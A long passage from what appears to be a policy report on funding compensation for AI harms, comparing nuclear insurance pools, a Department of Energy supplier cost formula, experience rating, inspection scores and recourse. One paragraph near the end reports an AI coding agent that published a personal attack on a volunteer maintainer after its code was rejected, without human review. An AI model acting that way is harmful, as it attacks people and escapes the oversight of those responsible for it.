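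The pattern of accidents can also upset the intended division. Suppose A's models cause nine accidents of $10 million each in addition to the one of $90 million, and the developer pays first, up to its limit. A pays $120 million of the $180 million total, or 67 per cent, which would require a correction under a 60 per cent threshold like the one in STOPIA and TOPIA. Lowering A's limit to $18 million would cut its share to 60 per cent, but A would then have even less reason to keep a large accident from growing.

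## Charging after an accident and weighting by risk: nuclear funds

Owners of US nuclear power plants contribute most of the money for a disaster only after it happens, as contributors to the oil funds do for large spills. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each owner buys private insurance for its site. It also promises to pay a further contribution, called a retrospective premium, if an accident at any large reactor in the country costs more than the insurance covers. In return, the law caps the owners' liability, which helped persuade private companies to build reactors.

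### How Price-Anderson divides the cost

Under Price-Anderson, if a faulty valve causes a radiation leak, nearby residents can sue the valve's manufacturer, but the operator's cover pays any damages the manufacturer owes. This is called economic channelling. The international nuclear treaties use legal channelling, under which residents could sue only the operator. Either way, the money comes from one source, so suppliers do not each have to insure against the same accident. After the most serious accidents, Price-Anderson also requires the companies to give up the defence that they were not at fault, so it then works much like a no-fault fund.

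The statute, reproduced by OpenJurist, requires large plants to carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell. That is currently $500 million per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The premium for a single-reactor site averaged about $1.1 million in 2025. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners divide the excess equally among the reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor. An owner pays no more than about $24.7 million per reactor in any year. The regulator adjusts these limits for inflation every five years.

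The pool contains 95 reactors, 94 of them operating and one, at San Onofre in California, closed but still participating.

| Source of money | Amount due | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million for the site | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge if that is not enough | up to $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
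| All three | | about $16.3 billion |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives a total of $15.5 billion because it leaves out the surcharge. If the damage were greater still, Congress would decide whether to provide more.

Suppose an accident causes $3 billion of damage. The site's insurers pay $500 million, and the other $2.5 billion is split among reactor owners at $26.3 million per reactor. A company with one reactor pays $24.7 million in the first year and the rest in the next. A company with twenty reactors owes $526 million. Each company owes the same amount whether the accident happened at its own plant or at one across the country.

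The premium does not vary with a reactor's safety record or, above a threshold of 100 megawatts, with its size. Smaller reactors are exempt from the pool. According to the American Nuclear Society, a professional association, private insurance and a government indemnity of up to $500 million cover accidents at those plants. This exemption could become more important because some new designs are small. One planned reactor listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) would produce 80 megawatts.

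No US accident has yet led to a retrospective premium. The worst, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, roughly half of the $140 million of insurance then available. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and the insurers repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The accident is good evidence that insurers can pay quickly, but because the owners of other reactors were not charged, it doesn't show how promptly they would pay for an accident at someone else's plant.

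### Collecting afterwards or saving beforehand

A fund that saved $15 billion for an accident that may never happen would tie up money its contributors could use elsewhere. If the owners could earn 8 per cent a year on their own investments and the fund earned 4 per cent, they would lose $600 million a year, or $6.3 million per reactor, which is several times what they now pay for insurance. The government may also borrow a large balance for other purposes, as it did with the vaccine fund's surplus.

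Collecting after an accident also means a fund does not have to guess in advance how much it will need. This would help an AI fund, which would start with few records of past losses.

The disadvantage is that a company may be unable to pay what it promised, and the accident itself can weaken the companies that have to pay for it. If a meltdown led the regulator to close every reactor of the same design, their owners would owe premiums while earning nothing from those plants. Similarly, a disaster caused by an AI agent might lead businesses to stop using agents, and the whole industry's revenue would fall just as its payments came due.

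The yearly limit makes the premiums easier to afford but slows their collection. The 95 reactors would supply only about $2.3 billion in the first year, and collecting the full $15 billion would take seven years. Under Price-Anderson, the regulator covers the gap by asking Congress for an advance or borrowing from the Treasury, then repays the money from later premiums. The regulator can also guarantee the premium of an owner that cannot pay and take a claim on its plant as security. Taxpayers therefore lend money and carry some of the risk of default, although the industry is meant to bear the final cost.

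Retrospective premiums give each operator a financial interest in every other operator's safety. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a reactor accident large enough to require the full premium. The expected cost is $158,000 a year for each reactor, so a company with twenty reactors could gain up to $3.2 million a year by helping to prevent such accidents. This gives operators one reason to support insurers' site inspections and the industry's peer reviews. A fund that collected money in advance could create the same interest by returning unspent money to its contributors, because an accident would then cost them their refund.

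The premium does less to reward an operator's care at its own plant. Once damage passes $500 million, a company with one reactor saves about one cent for each further dollar of harm it prevents, and a company with twenty saves 21 cents. Neither saves anything on damage beyond the pool's limit. Operators have much stronger reasons than the premium to avoid accidents, including the risk of losing the plant.

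### Why a few AI developers make a weaker pool

Suppose an AI accident costs $300 million, and the law makes Developers A and B pay $150 million each afterwards. If B fails, either A pays the whole $300 million or the victims receive $150 million less than they should. The accident may well cause B to fail, since the company whose model caused the harm would also lose customers and have to pay to fix its products.

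A nuclear operator that could not pay would leave a smaller gap. If an accident cost $100 million per reactor and the owner of one reactor could not pay, the owners of the other 94 could cover the shortfall with $1.1 million per reactor. The comparison makes the nuclear pool look slightly safer than it is, because some companies own many reactors, and the gap would be much larger if one of them could not pay.

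The number of payers matters even if every company is equally reliable. If each owes an equal share and has an independent 10 per cent chance of being unable to pay after a disaster, then with two developers there is a 19 per cent chance that at least half of the bill goes unpaid. With 95 payers, about a tenth of the money would still be missing on average, but the chance of losing half would be negligible. AI companies, however, use similar techniques, buy from the same suppliers and sell to the same customers, so their failures are not independent and one event could harm them all.

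One advantage of a small pool is that each member has more reason to help prevent the others' accidents. A bears half the cost of B's accidents, so it saves 50 cents for each dollar of harm it helps B prevent, compared with about a cent for the owner of a single reactor. But A and B are competitors, so they may not want to show each other their models, and competition authorities may not want them to cooperate closely.

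The fund can limit its dependence on B in several ways.

- It could require each developer to obtain a bank guarantee for its $150 million. At a fee of 2 per cent, this would cost each developer $3 million a year, and the bank would pay if the developer couldn't.
- It could collect half of the $300 million beforehand. If B then failed, only $75 million would be missing.
- It could make deployers contribute too. When all four companies pay in proportion to revenue, B's failure raises A's contribution from $100 million to $150 million, Deployer H's from $40 million to $60 million and Deployer C's from $60 million to $90 million.

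A bank guarantee seems the cheapest of these for a large, healthy developer. A bank would charge a weak company more or refuse it, which would give the fund useful information but could keep new companies out of the market. The law should also specify in advance whether the surviving companies must cover a default. If so, they need to count that possibility among their own liabilities. Otherwise, the government has to decide whether to protect the victims.

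### A formula for nuclear suppliers

Price-Anderson charges reactor owners but not their suppliers. For accidents abroad, however, Congress decided that American suppliers should pay, and the US Department of Energy wrote a formula for dividing the cost among them. The formula is a rare written rule for sharing a fund's cost along a supply chain.

The charge would arise under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, a treaty that took effect in 2015. A country that has a nuclear accident must provide an initial amount of compensation, generally at least 300 million Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or about $462 million in 2014. If the damage is greater, the other member countries contribute to an international fund, based mainly on their nuclear capacity and partly on their share of the United Nations budget, with a cap on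 what any one country pays. The department estimated that the United States would owe about $70 million per accident under the initial membership and about $150 million if all 30 countries with nuclear power joined.

The treaty places liability on the reactor's operator, so it protects American companies that sell parts and services to foreign plants. Congress reasoned that these companies should pay for that protection. The 2007 law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 17373*, required the department to recover the US contribution from suppliers "on the basis of risk", without shifting the cost to taxpayers. It listed factors to consider, such as the purpose and quantity of the goods, the hazard if they failed, the hazard of the plant that used them, and the quality of laws and regulation in the plant's country.

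The department published its proposal in the Federal Register (2014), the US government's official journal. It divided goods and services into two lists. Primary items were those most likely to contribute to a serious accident, such as safety systems, and had a weight of 2. Secondary items, such as equipment for handling fuel or processing waste, had a weight of 1. The lists omitted turbines and other equipment with no nuclear or safety function. A supplier's payment would follow from three steps:

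1. Exposure = (value of primary items sold × 2) + (value of secondary items sold × 1)
2. Share = the supplier's exposure ÷ the exposure of all suppliers
3. Payment = share × the US contribution

In the department's example, a supplier has sold $4 million of primary items and $2 million of secondary items. Its exposure is $4 million × 2 + $2 million × 1 = $10 million. All suppliers' exposure totals $500 million, so this supplier's share is 2 per cent. If the United States owes $150 million, the supplier pays $3 million.

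The example probably overstates the charge. It comes to 60 cents for every dollar of primary items ever sold because the total exposure is so small. Elsewhere in the proposal, the department defined a leading supplier as one with more than $500 million of relevant sales between 1960 and 2007. One such supplier could exceed the example's total for the entire industry, and a larger total would reduce the charge per dollar.

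The lists would have greatly affected what individual companies paid. If the department moved the example supplier's $4 million of sales to the secondary list, the supplier's exposure would fall to $6 million and the industry's to $496 million. The supplier's payment would drop from $3 million to about $1.8 million, and the other suppliers would pay the difference.

The formula rewards a supplier for selling less, or for selling items on the secondary list, but not for making a safer product. A company that added a backup system to a pump and raised the pump's price would increase its exposure. The weights also did not vary with the quality of a country's nuclear regulator, although the law had listed that as a factor.

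### Dividing the bill by sector

The department also offered an alternative, which would first divide the bill among four sectors.

| Sector | Share of the bill | Amount of a $150 million bill |
|---|---|---|
| Lead suppliers of whole facilities | 50% | $75 million |
| Equipment and technology | 25% | $37.5 million |
| Nuclear material and its transport | 15% | $22.5 million |
| Services | 10% | $15 million |

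Suppliers would then split their sector's amount in proportion to the number of facilities, the quantity of nuclear material or the value of sales, depending on the sector. Business connected with power reactors and fuel-reprocessing plants would count double. For example, a company that had supplied one power reactor would have an exposure of 2. If the facility sector's total exposure were 50, the company would pay 4 per cent of $75 million, which is again $3 million.

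Counting reactors avoids charging a company more because its reactor was expensive. But fixing each sector's percentage can produce odd results when a sector has few members. If three companies made up the facility sector, they would owe $25 million each on average, even if the accident began with a badly made pump from the equipment sector. A rule that made AI developers as a group pay half of every bill would have the same weakness. If one of two equal developers left the market, the other's share of the bill would rise from 25 to 50 per cent, even if its own risk stayed the same.

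### Charging only the final exporter

A nuclear plant contains parts from many companies, and a firm that sells valves to an American pump manufacturer may not know whether the pump will be exported. The department therefore proposed to charge only the final supplier, the company that obtained the export licence or authorisation. That company knows where the goods are going and what they are worth. Foreign victims would also be most likely to sue it, so it gains the most from the treaty's protection. If it wanted its own suppliers to share the cost, it could negotiate with them.

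The Contractors International Group on Nuclear Liability (2016), whose members included Westinghouse, Bechtel and GE Hitachi, objected that tying the charge to export licences was "fraught with problems". It wanted subcontractors to report their sales too, since up to 1,800 kinds of goods and services go into a nuclear plant. In 2014 the department had expected about 25 companies to report each year. In 2016 it estimated that 150 would have to complete a broader survey, and the group replied that the nuclear regulator's inspection programme for vendors already covered about 600. The group was right that the number of payers was very uncertain, though its large exporters also had an interest in having more companies share the bill.

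In AI, the final supplier is usually the deployer, though a developer is the final supplier of its own chatbot. Charging the final supplier would give the fund better information about use, since developers often don't know what their customers' products do. It would also avoid counting the same revenue twice.

The rule depends more on bargaining for AI than it does in the nuclear industry. Westinghouse can insist that a valve maker share the cost of a retrospective premium, but a small deployer has little bargaining power over a large developer. The fund could protect such a deployer by charging it first and giving it a legal right to recover a set share of the charge from the developer, regardless of their contract.

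### Old sales, small suppliers and caps

The department would have counted sales of primary items since 1960 and secondary items since 2008. It chose 1960 because companies had sold the equipment for many existing reactors decades earlier. Counting only recent sales would have made today's exporters pay for accidents at plants they might never have supplied. Some companies had suggested a rolling period of about five years, which the department rejected for the same reason.

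The Contractors International Group replied that companies had no warning of the charge before the law passed in December 2007 and often had no records from earlier years. All but one of its members wanted to count only sales from 2008 onwards. Counting earlier sales ties contributions more closely to risk, but it charges companies for decisions they can no longer change.

AI products have shorter lives, so a fund could look back over the years when a faulty model was in use. Suppose companies A and B each earned $10 billion in the year of an accident, but in the two previous years, when the same models were already in use, A earned $6 billion a year and B $2 billion. If the fund counted only the latest year, they would split a $300 million bill equally. Over all three years A earned $22 billion and B $14 billion, so A would pay about $183 million and B about $117 million. The fund should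 require companies to keep records of these earnings from the start, so that nobody has to reconstruct them after an accident.

The department proposed to exclude either suppliers with an exposure of less than about $1 million or all companies that met the government's definition of a small business. In its worked example, a supplier with an exposure of $1 million would owe $300,000. The Contractors International Group opposed a general exemption for small businesses, arguing that they could contribute to an accident as easily as large ones. A threshold based on exposure answers this objection better, because it exempts only companies with low nuclear sales, whatever their size.

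Every company that commented in response to the department's first inquiry wanted a cap on each supplier's payment. The department suggested 5 or 25 per cent of the bill, or $25 million, while the Contractors International Group asked for $5 million. Whether a cap works depends on the number of payers. With a $5 million cap, 150 suppliers could raise $750 million, but 25 could raise only $125 million, too little for a $150 million bill. The department would first have charged any shortfall to suppliers below the cap. If they all reached it and money was still missing, every supplier would have had to pay more than the cap.

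Suppliers could pay within 60 days or in five annual instalments with interest. As under Price-Anderson, the government might have to advance the money and wait for repayment. The department asked whether suppliers should have to prove in advance that they could pay, for instance with a bond. A supplier that failed to pay would owe its contribution plus a penalty of up to twice that amount.

### The dispute over data and the fate of the rule

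The most serious objection was that nobody had the data to support the weights. Most companies that commented on the department's first inquiry doubted that the department could rank the risks of particular goods objectively, and few offered rankings of their own. The department acknowledged the difficulty. It drew its lists from safety regulations and export controls, and based the sector percentages on its knowledge of the industry. These sources can show that a reactor's safety systems matter more than its waste equipment, but not that they matter exactly twice as much.

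The Contractors International Group also objected to any use of sales value, because the risk factors listed in the law did not include revenue. This is a fair criticism of value as a measure of danger. But the law also required the department to consider the quantity of goods, and it is hard to add up a reactor vessel, a software licence and a month of engineering work without using their prices.

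According to the Department of Energy's *Section 934 Report* (2018), companies found the proposal too complex and poorly supported, and wanted a new one. Some thought a simple, predictable and fair rule might be impossible, and some wanted Congress to reconsider charging suppliers, since other member countries did not. The department decided against asking Congress to change the law. It put its survey of suppliers on hold, planned to gather data from other sources and promised a revised proposal.

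The law required a final rule by December 2010. In spring 2024 the government's regulatory agenda still listed the rule as a long-term action, according to the American Action Forum's *Biden Harris S24 Unified Agenda and Regulatory Plan Long Term Potentially Major Rules* (2024). The department does not appear to have issued a revised proposal or a final rule since then, so the formula has never been used to divide an actual bill.

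A US defence law passed in December 2025 promotes wider membership of the treaty, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Creates Holistic Strategy to Support US Nuclear Industry Leadership* (2025). More members with reactors would mean a larger international fund and, on the department's estimates, a larger US contribution. If an accident led to a request for money before the department finished its rule, the government would have to pay and then argue with suppliers about their shares. An AI fund that charges companies after an accident could end up in the same position if it put off choosing its weights.

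### Risk weights in the invented fund

The nuclear formula can be applied to the invented AI fund by giving high-risk revenue a weight of 2 and all other revenue a weight of 1. A has $2 billion of high-risk revenue and $8 billion of other revenue, so its exposure is 2 × 2 + 8 = 12. The total exposure is 40, so each unit costs $300 million ÷ 40 = $7.5 million.

| Party | High-risk revenue | Other revenue | Exposure | Contribution | Contribution without weights |
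|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $2 billion | $8 billion | 12 | $90 million | $100 million |
| Developer B | $4 billion | $6 billion | 14 | $105 million | $100 million |
| Deployer H | $4 billion | none | 8 | $60 million | $40 million |
| Deployer C | none | $6 billion | 6 | $45 million | $60 million |

H now pays more than C, although it earns less. Each company pays 1.5 per cent of its high-risk revenue and 0.75 per cent of the rest. If the fund charged only the two deployers and used the same weights, H would pay $171 million and C $129 million.

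A weight of 2 is correct only if high-risk uses cause twice as much harm per dollar of revenue as other uses. In the earlier example of separate accounts, high-risk uses caused 2.4 cents of claims per dollar of revenue and other uses caused 0.3 cents. On those figures the weight should be 2.4 ÷ 0.3 = 8, and the contributions would be the same as under separate accounts.

| Weight on high-risk revenue | Developer A | Developer B | Deployer H | Deployer C |
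|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| 2 | $90 million | $105 million | $60 million | $45 million |
| 4 | $80 million | $110 million | $80 million | $30 million |
| 8 | $72 million | $114 million | $96 million | $18 million |

A's contribution falls as the weight rises, because it earns a smaller share of its revenue from high-risk uses than the industry as a whole. With a fixed weight of 8, C would pay 6 per cent of the bill every year, even if all of a year's accidents involved medical chatbots. With separate accounts, C would pay nothing in such a year. Weights spread the bill for a bad year over more companies, so they suit rare, large accidents better, while separate accounts match contributions more closely to actual claims.

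A higher weight also makes it more profitable to misreport revenue. If B described $1 billion of its high-risk revenue as ordinary, it would save $5 million at a weight of 2 and $14 million at a weight of 8. The other three companies would have to make up the difference, so they would have a reason to report B if they could detect the misreporting.

### Who would set AI weights

The companies could not easily agree on weights, because raising the weight from 2 to 8 would save A $18 million and C $27 million but cost B $9 million and H $36 million. A regulator or an independent actuary should therefore set the weights and publish the reasons. Companies could submit evidence, and the fund could require any company proposing a different weight to provide the data behind it.

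The fund could take its risk categories from existing legislation, such as the EU's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses. This would avoid years of argument about definitions. But legislators did not write that list to predict the cost of claims. It includes some hiring systems, which can discriminate against applicants but rarely injure anyone. If the fund covered only physical injury, a double charge on hiring software would be hard to justify.

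The best data would come from the fund's own claims. The fund could record the product, the use, the underlying model and the amount paid for each claim. It could then divide the total paid for each use by the revenue from that use. Deployers would have to report what their products do, as nuclear exporters report where their goods are going. Developers could then calculate their high-risk revenue from their customers' reports.

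The fund would have no claims to study in its first year, so it would base the initial weights on incident reports, safety tests and expert judgement. The abandonment of risk-based vaccine rates is a reason not to make these weights very precise. If experts agreed that medical advice was more dangerous than customer service but not on how much more, a low weight such as 2 would be a reasonable start for medical advice. More categories would allow finer distinctions but leave fewer claims in each.

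Actuaries have a standard way to move from judgement to data as claims accumulate, known as credibility weighting. In a simple version, the fund would calculate:

New weight = Z × ratio observed in claims + (1 − Z) × initial weight

Here Z is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the fund relies on its claims data. One common choice is Z = n ÷ (n + k), where n is the number of claims so far and k is a constant that is larger when claims vary more by chance. Suppose k is 300, the initial weight is 2, and the ratio calculated from the claims is 8. After 100 claims, Z is 0.25 and the new weight is 3.5. After 900 claims, Z is 0.75 and the weight is 6.5.

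One very large accident could still distort the ratio, so the fund could limit how much any single accident counts in the calculation while paying its victims in full. The fund would also need to update the weights more often than every five years, the interval Congress specified for nuclear suppliers, because a new model could make medical advice much safer, or a new kind of agent much more dangerous, within months. If the fund revised the weights annually and announced them before each year began, they would stay fairly current, and companies couldn't lobby over them after an accident, when they would know exactly how much each change was worth.

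## Adjusting contributions for safety effort

Deployer H pays $60 million because selling medical advice gives it a risk weight of 2, and it would pay the same if it stopped checking its answers for drug interactions. To reward care, the fund has to measure how each company runs its business as well as what kind of business it is. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, predicts that national compensation funds with a flat charge will encourage more carelessness than any other form of insurance. Trout's example is the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, whose main income is a fixed tax per barrel, and Trout considers such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation. Trout bases the prediction on theory and does not measure the effect.

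A fund can reward or penalise individual companies with four instruments.

| Instrument | What the fund measures | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience rating | The company's past claims | The fund's claims staff |
| Inspection score | The overall quality of its safety work | Expert inspectors |
| Discount | Whether it uses a particular precaution | An auditor or monitoring software |
| Recourse | Its conduct before one accident | The fund's investigators, then a court if the company disputes their findings |

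### Experience rating

Experience rating compares a company's claims with the number expected from similar companies. A simple formula uses the same credibility number, Z, that a fund can use to update its risk weights:

Factor = Z × (actual claims ÷ expected claims) + (1 − Z)

The fund multiplies a company's contribution by the factor (1 − Z) + Z × (actual claims ÷ expected claims). Suppose Z = n ÷ (n + 300), where n is the number of claims expected. A large deployer with 1,200 expected claims has a Z of 0.8. If it has only 600 claims, its factor is 0.6 and its contribution falls by 40 per cent. A small deployer with 12 expected claims has a Z of about 0.04, so halving its claims cuts its contribution by only 2 per cent. The small deployer gets little credit because having six claims instead of twelve could easily be luck.

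If claims are similar in size, the large deployer eventually saves about 80 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents, before the fund adjusts everyone's payments to meet its budget. H saves only 13 cents when all four companies pay by revenue.

Workers' compensation in the United States, which pays for injuries at work regardless of fault, uses a more elaborate version. An employer's premium depends first on its industry and then on its own claims, usually over three years, though very small employers are exempt from the second step. The usual formula counts the first part of each claim in full and only a fraction of the rest. Ten minor injuries therefore raise the premium more than one severe injury with the same total cost. The formula gives more weight to frequent injuries because they are better evidence of a dangerous workplace.

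Studies suggest that this saves lives, though few isolate the effect of experience rating. John Ruser's 1985 study of US manufacturing compared states and years with different benefit levels. Higher benefits were associated with more reported injuries, but less so in industries with large firms, whose premiums follow their own claims more closely. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi combined a survey of workers with records of deaths at work, and estimated in 1989 that death rates would be over 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation. Their estimate covers the whole system, not just experience rating. A 2007 review by Emile Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries.

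Employers can also reduce their claims without reducing injuries. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon surveyed firms in Quebec and found that experience rating led them both to improve safety and to contest or manage claims more aggressively. A later study in British Columbia estimated that employers pressed or induced between 4 and 13 per cent of injured workers not to claim. A fall in claims is therefore weak evidence of a fall in injuries unless hospital records or surveys show the same trend.

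An AI company has less power over an injured patient than an employer has over a worker, because it can't threaten her job. But it can offer her a refund in exchange for silence, or delete the conversation that would connect her injury to its product. The fund could let patients and hospitals report directly to it, require companies to disclose private settlements, and count a concealed claim several times in the company's rating.

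### Why a clean record says little about disasters

Suppose a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance. The careful developer has a 99 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the careless one has a 90 per cent chance. If the fund starts with an estimate of 50 per cent that a developer is careless, ten years without a disaster would lower that estimate only to 48 per cent. Lowering it to 10 per cent would take about 243 years without a disaster.

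Frequent claims reveal far more about a product's safety than rare ones do. If a careful chatbot causes about 100 injuries a year and a careless one causes 200, one year of claims will nearly always be enough to tell them apart.

Delay weakens experience rating too. Trout gives the example of asbestos. People were exposed to it in the 1950s and 1960s and sued decades later. By then a company might no longer exist, and a higher premium could not change what its managers had done. Harm from AI could be similarly delayed if a system writes control software with a flaw that does no damage for years.

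Even without a record of claims, insurers can estimate the risk of a disaster by working through how it might happen. Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* that the US government should require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks.

Nuclear insurers have had some success at estimating risk. A 1981 study that Trout cites inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's main estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Insurers do much worse with dangers they have not thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge,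 and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

A good estimate for the whole industry helps a fund decide how much money it may need. But it does not show which of two developers is more dangerous, so the fund needs other evidence to charge them differently.

### Inspection scores for banks and nuclear plants

US regulators have scored banks to set their deposit insurance rates since 1993. Until then, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, charged all banks the same rate. The new system sorted banks into nine groups by how much capital they had and how sound their supervisors judged them to be. The safest banks paid 23 cents per $100 of deposits and the riskiest paid 31 cents. For a bank with $1 billion of deposits, the difference was $800,000 a year.

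Most banks soon had the same score. Once the fund reached its legal target, the FDIC charged the best-rated banks nothing, and from 1996 to 2006 more than nine in ten banks paid no premium. Nearly 500 banks failed between 2008 and 2013, at a cost of about $73 billion, and in 2009 the FDIC had to collect three years of premiums in advance. An AI fund could avoid part of this problem by keeping a minimum charge even when it has a surplus, and by revising any score that puts almost every company in the top group.

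It is hard to tell whether the premiums made banks safer. The 1991 law that introduced them also required regulators to intervene sooner when a bank ran short of capital, which could have had the same effect. Banks can also improve their figures just before a reporting date, for example by temporarily reducing their borrowing.

Nuclear insurers rely more on engineers than on accounts. American Nuclear Insurers, the insurance pool for US plants, uses its own inspectors' findings to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a site's basic premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. The data come from Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), which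 concludes from case studies that insurance can improve safety in emerging technologies.

The correlation is encouraging because experts from three organisations seem to recognise the same weak plants. But Trout does not give its size, and the three sets of scores may not be fully independent. American Nuclear Insurers' inspectors communicate openly with the other two bodies to avoid duplicating work, according to the insurer's *Engineering for Safety*. Agreement between inspectors also doesn't prove that their scores predict accidents, or that the surcharges make plants safer. A 20 per cent surcharge on the average premium of $1.1 million would be $220,000 a year, which is little money for a nuclear plant.

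INPO probably has more influence, although it relies less on money. Utility officials credit it with helping to raise the share of time that American plants run, from about 60 per cent in 1980 to more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). This measures reliability, which also depends on experience and government regulation. The article attributes INPO's success to private but very critical reviews involving top executives from every plant, rather than to penalties or public embarrassment.

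INPO can nevertheless be severe. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) describes how INPO got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by sharing its unheeded warnings with the company's board and the federal regulator. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities also requires its members to belong to INPO, so a plant can't easily leave to escape criticism. Wolak and Taylor, who compared risk regulation in finance and nuclear power, cite INPO's monitoring and incentives as a reason for the nuclear industry's relative success.

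### Discounts for verified measures

A discount rewards a precaution that the fund can check, so it can work even where accidents are rare. Insurers have long used prices to encourage precautions. The Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, encouraged its members to build with brick, as Trout, Dattani and Kvist recount in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Modern insurers also grade American communities on how strictly they enforce their building codes and set prices accordingly, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers can also make a precaution a condition of cover, as many cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login.

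Some of the better evidence comes from car insurers that monitor driving electronically. In a US study that Trout cites, drivers who accepted monitoring for a possible discount were already safer than average, and they became 30 per cent safer once they were monitored. The discount therefore rewarded both existing care and real improvement. Monitoring also measured how they drove, which is harder to fake than a certificate.

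A company can install a precaution to get a discount and then make little use of it. H could buy a drug-interaction database but show its warnings in small type, or let patients dismiss them with one click. An auditor should therefore send test questions to the live product and check a random sample of its logs. A discount also gives companies a reason to keep paying for a listed measure after it becomes obsolete. The fund could let each discount expire after a set period, perhaps one year, and renew it only if the measure still prevents harm.

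### Recourse against reckless companies

Recourse against a reckless company depends on how it behaved before a particular accident. A statute could define reckless conduct to include concealing earlier injuries or releasing a model after the company's own tests found that it recommended lethal doses.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 provides a model for this. If a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the car's insurer must compensate the people injured, who can include the person in the driving seat. Anyone else liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer, is then liable to the insurer. If the insurer recovers more than it paid, it must give the excess to the victim.

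The Act lets a victim receive compensation without investigating the car's software, but an insurer that wants to recover the money from the manufacturer still has to investigate, because it must prove that the manufacturer was negligent or the product was defective. British product liability law also has a defence for defects that scientific knowledge could not have revealed when the product was supplied. A manufacturer might use this defence for an unforeseen machine-learning failure, and if it succeeded, the insurer would bear the loss. Insurers have had little chance to test these rules, because Britain is only beginning to allow self-driving vehicles on its roads.

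The Act lets insurers pursue any manufacturer that is liable, however minor its fault. An AI fund could seek recourse only for reckless conduct, so it would not have to argue about fault in every case. Spending $60,000 on lawyers to recover a single award of $40,000 would lose money. But if the same reckless release led to 2,000 awards of that size, the fund could seek to recover $80 million.

Yao discusses a case in which the reckless party is hard to identify. In February 2026 a volunteer software maintainer reported that an AI coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to respond to people and write blog posts, and had not reviewed the post before it appeared. The operator could have required approval before publication, and the agent's designers could have built in that requirement.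 Interaction logs would help the fund decide which of them was reckless. California's AB 316 stops defendants from escaping liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

Companies could respond to the threat of recourse by keeping fewer logs, so the fund should require them to preserve relevant records and presume recklessness if they destroy any after an accident. Recourse also fails against a company with no money, as motor funds find when they pursue uninsured drivers. If the fund does recover an award, it should remove that claim from the company's experience rating so that the company does not pay twice.

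### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

Some researchers want insurers to apply these instruments to the developers of the most advanced models. Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm overall if insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. This is most likely when a specialised insurer covers a few large customers against catastrophic risks. In studies of pollution insurance, for example, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for catastrophic leaks appeared to reduce those leaks.

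But Trout also has doubts about frontier AI, because the risks are new and change quickly, there are almost no past losses to study, and most of the relevant experts work for the developers. Trout accepts the argument of Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two scholars of cyber insurance, that insurers will find it very hard to price one developer's technology against another's. Insurers can more easily base premiums on a company's size and the sectors it serves. Such premiums can discourage a developer from expanding too fast, but they give it little reason to make its model safer. Trout adds that insurers can require specific precautions even if they cannot price them.

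Liability insurers may also find it cheaper to avoid paying than to prevent harm. Schwarcz and Wolff found that some cyber insurers help their customers hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. A no-fault fund reduces this incentive because the victim doesn't need evidence of fault, although a company facing recourse would still have a reason to hide it.

Trout would prefer a law requiring each of the few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against specified catastrophes. Developers could not use their own insurance subsidiaries to meet the requirement, because a subsidiary would do little to challenge its parent. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell several hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the insured amount. Cover of $300 million would cost $18 million to $30 million a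 year. The market would probably fail for cover well above $500 million.

The developers would therefore have a reason to form a mutual, an insurer they owned. If they refused, the government could force ordinary insurers to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose that such a mutual enforce safety standards, have its members review one another's incidents, and pool their money for safety research. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers, without experts finding out what went wrong.

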